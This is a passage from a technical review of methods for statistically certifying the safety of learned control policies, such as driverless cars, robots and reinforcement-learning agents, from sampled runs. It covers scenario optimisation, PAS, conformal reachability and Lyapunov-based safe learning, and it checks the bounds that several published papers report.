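2. Compare f with ρ on K randomly drawn settings, and let λ be the largest difference.
3. Use a neural network verifier to check whether f(θ) − λ is at least 0.2 m for every θ.
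4. If the check fails, add simulations where the surrogate did badly and try again. After six rounds without success, split the range of the most influential setting in half and repeat the procedure on each half.

If the K settings are independent of the ones that trained f, and

ε ≥ (2/K) × (ln(1/δ) + 1)

then with confidence 1 − δ, the surrogate is wrong by more than λ on at most a share ε of all settings. Li and colleagues chose ε = 1 percent and δ = 0.1 percent, which requires K to be at least 1,582. When step 3 succeeds, the car therefore keeps its distance in at least 99 percent of settings. When it fails but no simulation has broken the rule, they make the same 99 percent claim from the samples alone and regard it as weaker evidence.

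This bounds the failure probability no more tightly than ordinary random testing does, since 688 random runs without a failure also establish a limit of 1 percent at 99.9 percent confidence. That limit is also far above the failure rates that matter on the road. Lowering ε to 1 in 10,000 would require about 158,000 comparisons, or more than eight months of computing at the 2.3 minutes each random simulation took. The 99.9 percent confidence also applies only to a single check. Six rounds in each of up to seven blocks could raise the total chance of error to about 4 percent.

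The surrogate is more useful for showing which settings pass and which fail. The nine cases were two versions each of four scenarios and one version of a fifth, in which another car runs a red light. Five cases passed at one of the two levels, and the other four contained confirmed failures. Two cases, one of emergency braking and one of following a pedestrian, passed the surrogate check for all settings. In the other version of emergency braking, the surrogate was at first wrong by up to 8.21 m. After the split, its error in the half with the higher sun was 1.32 m, and that half passed.

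Large surrogate errors also led Li and colleagues to faults that tests based on crashes would have missed. Interfuser stopped for any red light it detected, however far away, and in one case for a light that did not exist. It also braked repeatedly for the same stop line. A car that stops in the middle of the road keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, so it scores well on a test based on distance.

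For comparison, Li and colleagues searched the emergency braking and pedestrian-following cases for up to 14 days with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most dangerous settings found so far. It found no failures in the regions that had passed the surrogate check. In one pedestrian case that had passed only the weaker test, it found six failures in 3,150 simulations. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the true failure rate is below 6/3,150, because the search is biased towards dangerous settings. That is plausible, but 6/3,150 is not a guaranteed upper bound, since the search may have concentrated on the wrong part of the scenario.

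### Real traffic frequencies

QuantiVA draws its settings uniformly, so its 1 percent is a share of possible settings, not of real encounters. In one pedestrian-crossing case, Interfuser was more likely to come too close in clear weather with a high sun, possibly because it drove more cautiously in fog and darkness. So in a sunny city, it could fail in a larger share of real crossings than of simulated ones.

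Engineers can correct for this only if they know how common each kind of weather is, and they need the same information to use importance sampling. In the slippery-road example, the weight of 1/1,000 is correct only if one encounter in 1,000 happens on a slippery road. If the true figure is one in 200, the failure probability is five times the estimate, and more test runs will not reveal the mistake.

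Engineers therefore still need part of the transition model, but they can measure that part without waiting for crashes. To estimate the share of slippery encounters to within 10 percent, they need to record about 100 slippery encounters, which means recording about 100,000 encounters in all. Any car with suitable sensors can record them, including one with a human driver. Combining this estimate with the results of the 900 test runs gives the failure probability to within about 14 percent.

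It is harder to estimate how often other drivers will behave in a given way, because their behaviour depends on the car they are reacting to. If people cut in more often ahead of a driverless car because they expect it to yield, those manoeuvres will be too rare in records of human traffic. Engineers using these records would then underestimate the crash rate, even if their simulator reproduced every crash perfectly.

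## Certifying a region of states from sampled runs

If a car's failures all happen at high speeds and short gaps, the operator can prevent them by keeping the car out of those states. To do that, the operator needs to know in which states the policy is safe, as well as how often it is safe.

The simplest method is to divide the starting states into cells and test each cell separately. With ten bands of speed, 1,000 runs without a failure in each, and a total error chance δ of 0.001 split across the bands, the upper limit on the failure probability is 0.92 percent in every band. But this takes 10,000 runs for just one state variable.

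Engineers can instead describe the region with a formula that has a few adjustable parameters, and fit the parameters to the runs. But they then judge the region by the same runs. A boundary drawn to exclude every failure in those runs will look perfect on them, just as the best of 20 saved policies looks better than it is.

### Fitting a boundary to the runs

Suppose engineers want to know how much room the braking car needs at speeds from 10 to 15 m/s. They make 1,000 stops at random speeds on a random selection of roads and record the distance each stop takes. They then find the straight line with the lowest average height that has no point above it. Suppose this line is

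gap = 3.6v − 18

which gives 18 m at 10 m/s and 36 m at 15 m/s. The candidate safe region contains every combination of speed and gap on or above the line. The engineers need to know how often a future stop will take more room than the line allows.

This is an example of a *chance-constrained problem*. The engineers choose m parameters φ, here the slope and height of the line, to

minimise J(φ) subject to P(a new run breaks the requirement under φ) ≤ ε

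where J is the quantity they want to keep small. Solving this exactly would require the probability distribution of runs, and therefore the transition model. *Scenario optimisation* replaces the probability with a sample:

minimise J(φ) subject to the requirement holding for N sampled runs, except for k that the engineers discard

Campi and Garatti (2010), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, give the guarantee for the solution. With confidence 1 − δ, it breaks the requirement on a new run with probability at most ε, provided that

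C(k + m − 1, k) × Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N − i) ≤ δ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, k + m − 1

For N = 1,000 and δ = 0.001, the smallest ε that satisfies this is:

| Discarded runs | 1 parameter | 2 parameters | 5 parameters | 33 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.5% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 2.9% | 4.0% | 10.4% |

The braking line has two parameters, so at most 0.9 percent of future stops will need more room than it allows. If the engineers discard the ten stops that push the line up most, the line might drop to 3v − 15, which allows only 30 m at 15 m/s. The limit on future stops that need more room then rises to 2.9 percent. Campi and Garatti show the same trade-off with a curved strip that must contain 2,000 data points. Discarding 90 points narrows the strip from 6.08 to 2.06 units but raises the limit on new points outside it from 1.7 to 9.7 percent.

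With one parameter, the formula is identical to the Clopper–Pearson equation, with discarded runs in place of failures. Each further parameter loosens the limit. When the engineers discard no runs, at most two points determine the lowest line, and removing any other point leaves it unchanged. If they add one more run to the original 1,000, the new point can lie above the old line only if it is one of the points that determine the line for all 1,001. Since any of the 1,001 runs is equally likely to have come last, the probability of this is at most 2/1,001. With m parameters and N original runs, it is at most m/(N + 1). This probability is an average over possible sets of N runs, from which the theorem derives a limit that holds with high confidence.

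The theorem has four conditions:

- The runs are independent and come from the same distribution as future runs.
- For any single run, the parameter settings that satisfy the requirement form a convex set. If two settings satisfy it, so does every setting on the straight line between them.
- The sampled problem always has exactly one solution.
- The solution breaks the requirement on every discarded run.

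The braking line satisfies all of them. Each stop requires only that the line pass on or above one point, and if two lines pass on or above that point, their average does too.

Even then, the limit is an average over the tested speeds, so the line could be too low for most stops from a rarely tested speed.

### PAS: a barrier fitted to a policy's runs

In *PAS* ("probably approximate safety"), Singh and Easwaran (2024) apply scenario optimisation to policies trained by reinforcement learning. They assume that the verifier has neither the transition model nor a list of unsafe states, but it does need a simulator that can run the policy and return a cost at every step. A run fails if its total discounted cost exceeds a threshold α.

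In one task, an agent has to reach a goal without entering an ellipse. Each step inside the ellipse adds a penalty of 10, so with α = 20 and no discounting, a run can spend two steps there without failing. With a discount factor of 0.99, a run fails if it spends its first three steps there, but not if it spends three steps there from step 50 onwards.

According to a footnote in the paper, the algorithm has no access to the ellipse's location, but the simulator uses it to generate the costs. So the unsafe set is unknown to the verifier, even though someone defined it in the simulator.

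Singh and Easwaran use a linear barrier, B(s) = w·s + b, and look for a region that the policy's runs do not leave. Their region contains the states where B is zero or positive, the opposite of the sign convention in the earlier braking example. The program chooses w and b to

minimise the largest −B(s′) over states s′ that follow a state in the region, subject to P(cost incurred inside the region ≤ α) ≥ 1 − ε

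The algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose an initial barrier whose region contains the starting states.
2. Run the policy N times and discard the k runs whose total cost exceeds α.
3. In the remaining runs, find every state inside the region and the state that came next.
4. If any of those next states are outside the region, take the one with the lowest B and adjust w and b to raise B there.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times.

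The limit on the failure probability is then

ε = (k + L + √(L² + 2kL)) / N, where L = ln(1/δ)

Singh and Easwaran tested PAS on the navigation task and on two standard control problems. In one, a car has to climb out of a valley. In the other, a cart balances a pole. Each of these had positions that the policy was supposed to avoid. For each task they trained one policy briefly and another for longer, both with PPO. With 10,000 runs, δ = 0.00001 and α = 20, the results were:

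| Task | Training steps | Guaranteed share of safe runs | Unsafe states in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 100,000 | 33.3% | 54,641 |
| Navigation | 500,000 | 99.7% | 2,431 |
| Mountain car | 1 million | 30.3% | 11,218 |
| Mountain car | 5 million | 82.4% | 9,433 |
| Cart and pole | 300,000 | 14.1% | 16,287 |
| Cart and pole | 1 million | 98.4% | 783 |

The better-trained policy received the higher guarantee in every task, and the figures changed little beyond about 5,000 runs. But the regions also contain unsafe states, so an operator could not rely on them to show where a system is safe. The last column gives the number of recorded unsafe states inside each region, and even the best policy had hundreds. For the mountain car, longer training raised the guaranteed share of safe runs from 30 to 82 percent but removed only about a sixth of the unsafe states from the region.

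Singh and Easwaran also point out that the guarantee is wrong if the verifier discards only some of the failed runs. With a stricter threshold of α = 15, roughly 8,000 of the briefly trained navigation policy's 10,000 runs failed, and the guaranteed share of safe runs was about 20 percent. If k, the number of discarded runs, is set to 100 instead of including every failed run, the formula gives 98.4 percent.

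### What the PAS guarantee rests on

The PAS program does not satisfy the theorem's convexity condition. Take a cart on a track that is unsafe beyond 1 m in either direction, and a run with two costly steps, at −1.2 m and 1.2 m. Suppose α allows at most one costly step. The barrier B(s) = s satisfies the requirement because its region is the right half of the track, which contains only one of the steps. B(s) = −s also satisfies it, with the left half. The midpoint of these two barriers is B(s) = 0, whose region is the whole track. That region contains both costly steps, so B(s) = 0 violates the requirement.

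The program also has no unique solution. Once the algorithm has discarded every run whose total cost exceeds α, the remaining runs satisfy the constraint for any region, since the cost incurred inside a region cannot exceed the cost of the whole run. Then b can grow without limit, which raises B everywhere and keeps improving the objective, and the region eventually covers every state. The algorithm avoids this only because it stops adjusting the barrier when no next state is outside the region.

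Nevertheless, the published percentages are valid, for a simpler reason. For any region, the probability that a run's cost inside the region exceeds α is at most the probability that its total cost exceeds α. Engineers can bound the second probability by counting failed runs, as in any pass-or-fail test. With 100 failures in 10,000 runs and δ = 0.00001, the Clopper–Pearson limit is 1.5 percent and the PAS formula gives 1.6 percent. The theorem also accounts for the number of parameters, which the PAS formula omits, and would give 1.9 percent for the five-parameter navigation barrier.

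So each percentage is a slightly loose limit on how often whole runs fail, and fitting the barrier doesn't change it. PAS needs no transition model to show how often a policy is safe, but it doesn't establish in which states the policy is safe.

An earlier paper, *Probably Approximate Safety Verification of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (Xue, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019), does certify a region, but it assumes that the equations of motion and the unsafe set are known. Its method uses a barrier with adjustable coefficients, usually a polynomial, and applies interval arithmetic to guarantee that the barrier is positive throughout the unsafe set and that no run can cross it. Random starting states are used only to fit the barrier. The coefficients appear linearly in every constraint, so the fitting problem is convex. Every starting state with a barrier value of zero or less is safe forever, and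 ε limits only the share of starting states that the region leaves out. In PAS, however, runs inside the region can fail.

### Two barriers in a compressed image space

Prashant and Easwaran extend PAS by working from camera images, using the fitted barriers to decide what the policy should practise next, and labelling whole runs as safe or unsafe instead of adding up costs.

A linear barrier on raw pixels would have thousands of parameters, and similar situations can produce very different pixels. Prashant and Easwaran therefore train a *variational autoencoder*. One half of this network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and the other half reconstructs the image from the list. Images that look alike tend to get similar lists.

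They fit two linear barriers to these compressed images. The first begins as a region around the initial states and grows, using the safe runs. The second begins as almost the whole space and shrinks, using the unsafe runs. States inside the larger region but outside the smaller one are "tentatively unsafe", and the policy needs more training there.

Their method provides that practice by searching the recorded runs for starting states that led to tentatively unsafe states, or to states that look similar, and then continuing training from those starting states only. Reconstructing a tentatively unsafe state and starting the simulator from it would be the more obvious approach, but it needs a highly configurable simulator and an expert to set up the scene.

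Prashant and Easwaran tested this on CartPole, the task with the cart and pole, and on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. They trained each policy with PPO for 100,000 episodes, retrained it for another 100,000, and compared the result with six other ways of using the second 100,000. These included more ordinary PPO, PPO with 20 percent random actions, and PPO with noise added to the transitions. The other three were published methods that generate training tasks for the policy. The table gives the lower and upper limits on the failure probability, with N = 1,000 and δ = 0.001, and the average reward on a scale from 0 to 1:

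| Training | Ant limits | Ant reward | CartPole limits | CartPole reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.11–0.41 | 0.62 | 0.21–0.48 | 0.80 |
| Prashant and Easwaran | 0.09–0.18 | 0.94 | 0.10–0.15 | 0.96 |
| More PPO | 0.20–0.45 | 0.81 | 0.21–0.43 | 0.91 |
| PPO, random actions | 0.22–0.48 | 0.77 | 0.19–0.52 | 0.83 |
| PPO, noisy transitions | 0.12–0.51 | 0.74 | 0.12–0.51 | 0.62 |
| CoDE | 0.08–0.29 | 0.93 | 0.15–0.29 | 0.97 |
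| Genetic curriculum | 0.14–0.45 | 0.90 | 0.06–0.24 | 0.93 |
| Adversarial curriculum | 0.09–0.24 | 0.96 | 0.10–0.19 | 0.95 |

Their method had the lowest upper limit on both tasks. The adversarial curriculum, which trains the policy against deliberate disturbances, had the next lowest and earned slightly more reward on Ant than their method. Continuing the same PPO training barely changed the limits, so the choice of practice states seems to have mattered more than the extra practice.

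### Checking the published limits

Prashant and Easwaran calculate their limits from a corollary to the scenario theorem:

ε = (k + m − 1 + √(2(k + m − 1) ln(1/δ))) / N

With one parameter and no violations, this is zero for any number of runs, so a single clean run would prove that the policy never fails. For 1,000 clean runs, the theorem itself gives 0.7 percent.

The corollary's figure can also be far too low when there are violations, because it omits the theorem's first factor, C(k + m − 1, k). For example, if the autoencoder compressed each image to 32 numbers, a linear barrier would have 33 parameters. With ten discarded runs out of 1,000, the corollary would give 6.6 percent and the theorem 10.4 percent. Engineers should therefore solve the theorem's inequality numerically, which takes a fraction of a second.

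The published pairs are also hard to reconcile with the two programs. The first program requires every run to be safe and the second requires every run to be unsafe, so each run violates exactly one of them and the two counts of violations add up to N. By the corollary, the two limits must then add up to at least 1. Every pair in the table adds up to 0.71 or less, so the limits must come from some other count.

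As in PAS, a run's label doesn't depend on the barrier, so no choice of parameters can make an unsafe run satisfy the first program or a safe run violate it. The limits describe the policy's runs as a whole, and engineers could get tighter ones by counting unsafe runs. With 1,000 runs and an error chance of 0.001 on each side, the exact lower and upper limits are never more than about 10 percentage points apart. On Ant, the published limits before retraining were 30 points apart.

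The retraining is therefore the useful part of the method. The comparison with other training methods is encouraging, although it used tasks with known unsafe sets. Simply counting failures on fresh runs would be a stronger test of the retraining.

None of the policies is close to what a road vehicle needs. The best upper limit in the table, 15 percent, would allow a car to fail on about one trip in seven. Even after 1,000 runs without a failure, the limit would be about one failure in 145. Certifying much lower rates takes at least as many failure-free runs with the scenario theorem as with ordinary counting.

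### When the engineer supplies the barrier

*A Barrier-Based Scenario Approach to Verify Safety-Critical Systems* (Akella and Ames, 2022) also treats the dynamics and the controller as unknown, but it requires the engineer to supply a candidate barrier h. For a group of robots, h is the smallest distance between any two of them minus the distance they have to keep, so a negative h means that two robots are too close. The engineer therefore has to know what counts as unsafe, and the region to be checked is fixed in advance as the states where h is zero or positive.

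The only parameter to fit is γ, which measures how quickly the margin shrinks. It is the largest number for which

h(next state) ≥ γ × |h(current state)|

in every sampled transition. If the margin shrinks from 0.20 to 0.19 m in one step, γ can be at most 0.95. A negative γ reveals a transition that ended with a negative margin, which is a counterexample. If γ is zero or positive, no sampled run broke the rule.

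Each transition sets an upper limit on γ, so the problem is convex, and with one parameter the theorem reduces to (1 − ε)^N = δ. Akella and Ames tested the method on the Robotarium, a laboratory of small wheeled robots that researchers can operate remotely. They simulated 100 runs of 100 steps each with three robots and found γ = 0.953. Counting all 10,000 transitions as samples, they concluded with 99.9999 percent confidence that at most 0.14 percent of runs would break the distance rule.

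But the transitions within a run are not independent, since each begins where the last one ended. There were only 100 independent samples, and with N = 100 the limit is 12.9 percent. The calculation also treats the share of bad transitions as if it were the share of bad runs. If one run in 20 contained a single bad transition, 5 percent of runs would fail, but only 0.05 percent of transitions would be bad, which is well within the stated limit.

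The conclusion was probably still true of the simulator, because Akella and Ames then simulated 50,000 more runs and found a failure rate of about zero. This larger test is much better evidence than the original calculation.

On the real robots, one of 100 runs broke the distance rule, giving γ = −3.057. In 400 further runs, no transition had a ratio below −3.057, which Akella and Ames present as support for their bound. This result doesn't show that the 400 runs were safe, because a run can break the distance rule with a ratio of −1.

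They also tested a four-legged robot that had to stay at least 0.35 m from four obstacles. It did so in all 50 runs, which gave 12.5 minutes of data. They reported a limit of 0.19 percent based on the 7,500 transitions. Based on the 50 runs instead, the limit is 24 percent at the same confidence, or 5.8 percent at 95 percent confidence.

The remedy is to use only the lowest ratio from each run, so that N is the number of runs. The resulting limit is the same as for pass-or-fail tests with no failures, but γ also measures how close the system came to being unsafe. In the Robotarium simulation, the margin never shrank by more than 4.7 percent in a single 0.03 s step.

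### Testing a fitted region on fresh runs

The true boundary between safe and dangerous states is rarely a straight line. A neural network can fit a more complicated one, but training it is not a convex problem. *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019), a paper on scheduling power stations, observes that the theorem's proof uses convexity only to limit how many samples can determine the solution. If engineers can limit that number in another way, the guarantee still holds.

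Without convexity, having few parameters does not guarantee that a rule fitted to sampled runs will work on new states. A single number with enough decimal places could encode the starting states of all 1,000 test runs. A rule that uses that number to accept only those states has one parameter and fits the sample perfectly, but it would reject almost every new state.

In newer versions of the theory, engineers first find a solution and then count the samples that determined it. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) describes a limit that depends on this count, which is known as the *complexity*. Counting is easy when the boundary is a straight line, because the runs that matter are usually the ones the line touches. In a non-convex problem, a run far from the final boundary can also matter, because it may have ruled out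 a better boundary elsewhere.

The simplest solution is to fit the region on one set of runs, then test it unchanged on another. The second set was not used to draw the boundary, so the ordinary Clopper–Pearson limit applies to a region of any shape, with no condition on convexity or the number of parameters. Suppose engineers have 2,000 runs and δ = 0.001. If they fit the region on 1,000 runs and the other 1,000 all start inside it and pass, the limit is 0.69 percent. Applying the scenario theorem to a region fitted on all 2,000 runs, with none discarded, would give 0.46 percent for a boundary with two parameters but 2.7 percent for one with 33. At this confidence level, the theorem gives the tighter limit only for convex problems with up to four parameters.

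Only fresh runs that start inside the region count towards its limit. If 600 of the 1,000 runs start there and all 600 pass, the limit is 1.1 percent. If one fails and the engineers redraw the boundary to exclude it, they need another set of fresh runs.

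## Learning a model or a danger estimate and checking it

A test run records much more than whether the policy passed or failed. At ten steps a second, a one-minute run contains 600 transitions, each showing what one action did in one state. Engineers can use these transitions to fit a transition model and verify the policy against it, or to estimate the probability of failure from each state. In both cases, they also need to know how wrong the result could be.

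### Error margins that depend on the state

Gupta and Hwang put the same error margin around their fitted model everywhere. *Gaussian-process regression* gives a margin that varies with the state. It predicts the next state mainly from what happened in similar states, with a standard deviation that grows with distance from the data. For a model fitted to braking at 10 to 15 m/s, the standard deviation would be small at 12 m/s and large at 30 m/s.

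In *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*, Skovbekk, Laurenti and colleagues (2025) use such a model in a proof. They divide the state space into cells and calculate the lowest and highest probability of moving from each cell to every other, given the model's possible errors. A probabilistic model checker then sorts the starting states into those that meet the requirement, those that don't, and those it cannot decide.

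They call the problem "ill-posed" if the dynamics are completely unknown, so they assume that the dynamics belong to a class of well-behaved functions and that a known constant limits how sharply they vary. Samples alone cannot establish this limit, just as they cannot establish the smoothness constant L. Skovbekk and colleagues derive formal bounds for the constants in their error formula and point out that many earlier studies used ad hoc values, which strictly speaking invalidates the guarantee. The computing time is polynomial in the number of cells, but the number of cells in a regular grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as it did for Gupta and Hwang.

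### VELM: learning equations

Wang and Zhu try to recover the system's equations in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*. Their method, VELM, combines variables and constants using arithmetic, sines and cosines until it finds formulas that fit the recorded transitions. For a cart balancing a pole, it produced a formula that gives the cart's next position as its current position plus 0.02 times its velocity, which is correct for a time step of 0.02 s.

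VELM then takes the largest error e in the recorded data and assumes that the true next state is always within e of the formula's prediction. Short formulas suit reachability analysis, but the neural network policy is still hard to analyze. VELM therefore fits a simpler controller, with a separate linear rule for each time step, that imitates the network and passes verification in the learned model. VELM uses the network's action only if every next state possible under the model lies inside the region verified for the simpler controller. Otherwise it uses the simpler controller's action. The guarantee covers the network together with this override, and the network alone may still be unsafe.

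Suppose that, in any state and after any action, the true next state falls outside the band with probability less than δ_M. Wang and Zhu prove that the system is then safe at step t with probability at least

(1 − δ_M)ᵗ

With δ_M = 0.001, this is 82 percent after 200 steps. Reaching 99 percent requires a δ_M of about 0.00005. The paper's rule for choosing δ_M is far too lenient, because almost any model satisfies it. For a permitted failure chance δ over H steps, the rule requires δ_M < 1 − (1 − δ)/exp(H). The correct condition is δ_M ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/H).

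Wang and Zhu do not measure δ_M. They expect it to be small with enough data, but they take the band from the same transitions they used to fit the formula. Like Gupta and Hwang's margin, the band has to hold far from the data.

The method worked well on ten simulated tasks. The first policy had no override, since there was no model yet, but later policies committed almost no violations during training. Overall, VELM took 99.7 percent fewer unsafe steps than SPICE, an earlier method that uses a neural network model and looks only about five steps ahead. VELM also intervened less, for example overriding the policy 12 percent of the time on the cart-and-pole task, compared with 81 percent for SPICE. On a cruise-control task, the policy alone would have braked too late and hit the car in front.

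The largest task, a model of a molecular network, had seven state variables. On this task, VELM overrode the policy 49 percent of the time, and the policy earned less reward than one trained without safety constraints. VELM also depends on the dynamics having a compact formula, which is plausible for a cart or a pendulum but less so for a driver deciding whether to change lanes.

### ReCORS: bands calibrated on whole runs

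*Conformal prediction* sets an error band without assuming anything about the form of the dynamics. Suppose engineers have 1,000 runs that they did not use to fit the model. They find the model's largest error in each run and use the 901st smallest of these errors as the width of the band. If a new run comes from the same source, its largest error is equally likely to fall at any rank among the others, so the run stays within the band with probability at least 90 percent. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor, although the band will then be wide.

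*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, from February 2026, combines this idea with reachability analysis in a method called ReCORS. To verify a policy over K steps, it does the following:

1. Train a neural network to predict the next state from the current state and action, with extra weight on the variables that matter for safety.
2. From a starting state, predict K steps ahead by feeding each prediction back into the network, with the policy choosing the actions.
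3. Compare such predictions with real runs, and set a band for each step so that a whole run stays inside its bands with probability at least 1 − α.
4. Draw N new starting states and count how many have bands that never touch the unsafe set.

If V is the set of starting states that pass, the paper gives this lower bound on the probability Σ that a run stays safe:

Σ ≥ (|V|/N − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ)

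The square root comes from Hoeffding's inequality and allows for an unlucky draw of starting states.

The bands can be much narrower than those of a yes-or-no proof. In the earlier braking example, the car is predicted to stop 3.75 m short of the obstacle. The proof had to allow for a total error of 4.5 m, so it returned "unknown". ReCORS measures the total error directly. If the errors at each of the 30 steps are independent and spread evenly between −0.15 and 0.15 m, 90 percent of runs end within about 0.8 m of the prediction, so the band stays well short of the obstacle.

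The researchers tried two kinds of band to cover a whole run. The first divides α equally among the steps. With 1,000 calibration runs and α = 0.1, it works for at most 100 steps, because in longer runs each step's share of α is too small to calibrate. The second weights each step's error and calibrates the largest weighted error in the run, using 100 of the 1,000 runs to choose the weights. The two gave nearly the same result in most of the experiments.

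### Why the certificate stops at 83 percent

The experiments used α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and N = 2,000. Even if every starting state passes, the bound is

(1 − 0.0304) × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.829

so ReCORS could not certify more than about 83 percent safety, however good the policy was. More test runs would raise this ceiling only to 85.5 percent. A smaller α would raise it further but would make the bands wider, so fewer starting states would pass.

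Simple counting does much better. If all 2,000 new runs had been safe, the exact method would have put the safety probability above 99.85 percent at 95 percent confidence, without a transition model. ReCORS adds a forecast for each starting state, which shows where and when a run might become unsafe. Engineers can also change the unsafe set and repeat the check on the same data, as long as the policy behaves the same way. During training, ReCORS uses its bands to favour policies whose safety it can verify.

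### Coverage on average and from each start

The theorem behind the bound assumes that the calibrated guarantee holds "for every fixed initial state". Conformal prediction provides it only on average over starting states. (As printed, the assumption is also that the bands avoid the unsafe set, which is what the test is meant to find out. The argument needs the real run to stay inside its bands.)

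The difference can make the bound too high. Suppose a car starts 10 percent of its runs on ice, where the model is always wrong and the car always crashes. The other 90 percent start on dry roads, where the model is always right. The bands then cover 90 percent of runs, which is the required share, 1 − α. Now suppose that half of all starts pass the test, including all the icy ones, and that the car crashes from every start that doesn't pass. Only the dry starts that pass are safe, and they make up 40 percent of runs. But the bound is the share of starts that pass multiplied by 1 − α, which is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 percent, when there are enough tests to ignore sampling error.

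The remedy is to subtract α instead of multiplying by 1 − α. At most a share α of runs leave their bands, and in the worst case all of them begin at starts that passed. If x is the share of all starting states that would pass, then

Σ ≥ x − α

In the example, this gives the correct 40 percent.

The factor 1 − δ, here 0.95, also does not belong in the result. The share of sampled starts that pass can be misleadingly high by chance, and multiplying by this factor does not rule that out. The result should instead be stated with a confidence level.

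These corrections make little difference to the best certificates. If all 2,000 starts pass, x is at least 97 percent with 95 percent confidence, and subtracting 10 points leaves 87 percent. An unlucky set of 1,000 calibration runs could produce bands that cover only about 88 percent of runs, which would lower the result to about 85 percent, still above the paper's 83 percent. But if fewer than about 83 percent of the tested starts pass, the paper's bound can be too high.

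### The seven environments

The researchers tested ReCORS on seven simulated tasks:

| Task | Variables | Safety requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 4 | Pole nearly upright, cart within 2.4 m of the centre |
| Lane following | 3 | Within 0.7 m of the lane's centre, heading error below 45° |
| Drone in two dimensions | 6, plus 6 for the goal and nearest obstacle | Stay in the area, limit tilt, avoid obstacles |
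| Drone in three dimensions | 12, plus 8 for the goal and nearest obstacle | The same |
| Drone in two dimensions with moving obstacles | 6, plus the goal and nearest obstacle | At least 0.5 units from the nearest obstacle |
| CarGoal | 72 sensor and motion readings | Avoid hazards and fragile objects |
| HalfCheetah, a running robot | 17 | Keep to a speed limit |

The paper compares ReCORS with five methods that train policies under safety constraints: PPOLag, PCPO, CRPO, P3O and RESPO. On the cart-and-pole task, none of the five had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps (one second), while ReCORS kept a high guarantee for at least 50 steps. ReCORS also had few violations on all the tasks in simulations that ran much longer than the verified period.

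On both drone tasks with fixed obstacles, the RESPO and CRPO policies also stayed verifiably safe for a long time, but only because the drones had learned to stay roughly where they were, which earned them almost no reward. RESPO did the same with moving obstacles.

The comparison also favours ReCORS because only ReCORS trains policies to have narrow bands that stay clear of danger. A low certificate for one of the other policies may mean only that its movements are hard to predict. On HalfCheetah, for example, PPOLag and CRPO earned more reward than ReCORS but had weaker certificates.

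ReCORS needs a formula for the unsafe set and a policy that observes the whole state. A car with a blocked view of a side street cannot observe the whole state, and the researchers name this requirement as the most important open problem.

### Learning the probability of failure directly

Model-free reinforcement learning can estimate future danger in the same way as it estimates future reward. Let p(s) be the probability that a run from state s fails before it ends. Let c be 1 if the next state s′ is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and set p to 0 wherever a run ends, since c has already counted any failure. Then

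p(s) = the average of c + p(s′) over the possible next states

Probabilistic model checking calculates this average from the transition model. A learner without a model has only the next state that actually occurred, so it moves its estimate p̂ a small part of the way towards that result:

p̂(s) ← p̂(s) + η × [c + p̂(s′) − p̂(s)]

The learning rate η is the size of the step. When p̂ equals the true p everywhere, the term in brackets is zero on average, so the estimates stop drifting.

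Suppose a warehouse robot estimates the danger at 1 percent when a person is near and 0.2 percent when the way is clear, and η is 0.1. If the person walks away, the first estimate falls to 0.92 percent. If the robot hits the person, that estimate rises to 10.9 percent. Because a single rare failure can change an estimate so much, η must be small and the learner needs very many runs.

Besides the runs, this method requires only a detector that recognises an unsafe state when the machine enters one.

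### Expanding a safe set while learning

Huh and Yang (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications*, use such estimates to look for the safest policy and the states from which it fails with probability at most a chosen tolerance. To avoid excessive risk while learning, they use a *Lyapunov function*, which gives each state an upper bound on the probability of failure from there. The bound must not exceed the tolerance anywhere in the current safe set. At every step, the probability of failing now plus the average bound at the next state must not exceed the current bound. Any policy that meets these conditions fails with probability at most the tolerance from every state in the set.

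The method lets the policy change more when its risk of failure is further below the tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 20 percent, and from some state the current policy has a 5 percent chance of failing and its runs last 50 steps on average. The margin is 15 percentage points, or 0.3 points per step. The smallest per-step margin over the safe set limits how much the next policy can change. If the estimates are exact, every new policy is safe wherever the previous one was, so the safe set never shrinks.

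A cautious learner rarely visits the edge of this set, where its estimates are least reliable. Huh and Yang therefore add a second policy that explores the edge by taking as much risk as the conditions allow.

They tested this on a simulated point moving along a line, using a table of estimates and 100 million steps of experience. The exploring version identified 44 percent of the true safe set, compared with 34 percent for ordinary learning. They also tested it on a simulated two-joint arm, using neural networks. In that test, the share of all states that were unsafe but labelled safe was 4.1 percent for the exploring version, 7.3 percent for ordinary learning, and 5.2 percent for the Lyapunov method without extra exploration.

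Those errors show that the theoretical guarantee did not hold in the experiments. Huh and Yang acknowledge that the guarantees "cannot be strictly satisfied" in practice because the estimates are approximate. Results also varied between training runs, so Huh and Yang suggest training several times and choosing the best result. They could identify the best result in their experiments because they knew the true safe set, which an engineer would not know when the dynamics are unknown.

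### Estimating danger with a safer substitute

Learning how often a dangerous policy fails normally requires letting it fail. In *Online Model-free Safety Verification for Markov Decision Processes Without Safety Violation*, Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2023) reduce the number of failures by using a safer policy near danger. The engineer has to supply this safe policy and a "proxy set", a group of states that the system always passes through before it reaches a forbidden one. The safe policy acts in the proxy set, and the policy under test acts everywhere else.

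The method uses importance weights to estimate what the tested policy would have done in the proxy set. It multiplies each update there by the tested policy's probability of taking the observed action, divided by the safe policy's probability of taking it. In the paper's example, the tested policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, while the safe policy chooses the first 96 percent of the time, so the weights are 0.52 for the first action and 12.5 for the second.

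The example has 12 states. Eight are neither targets nor forbidden, and the safe policy acts in six of those. After 10 million runs, the method estimated the probability of failure from one state at 71.40 percent, compared with a true value of 71.44 percent.

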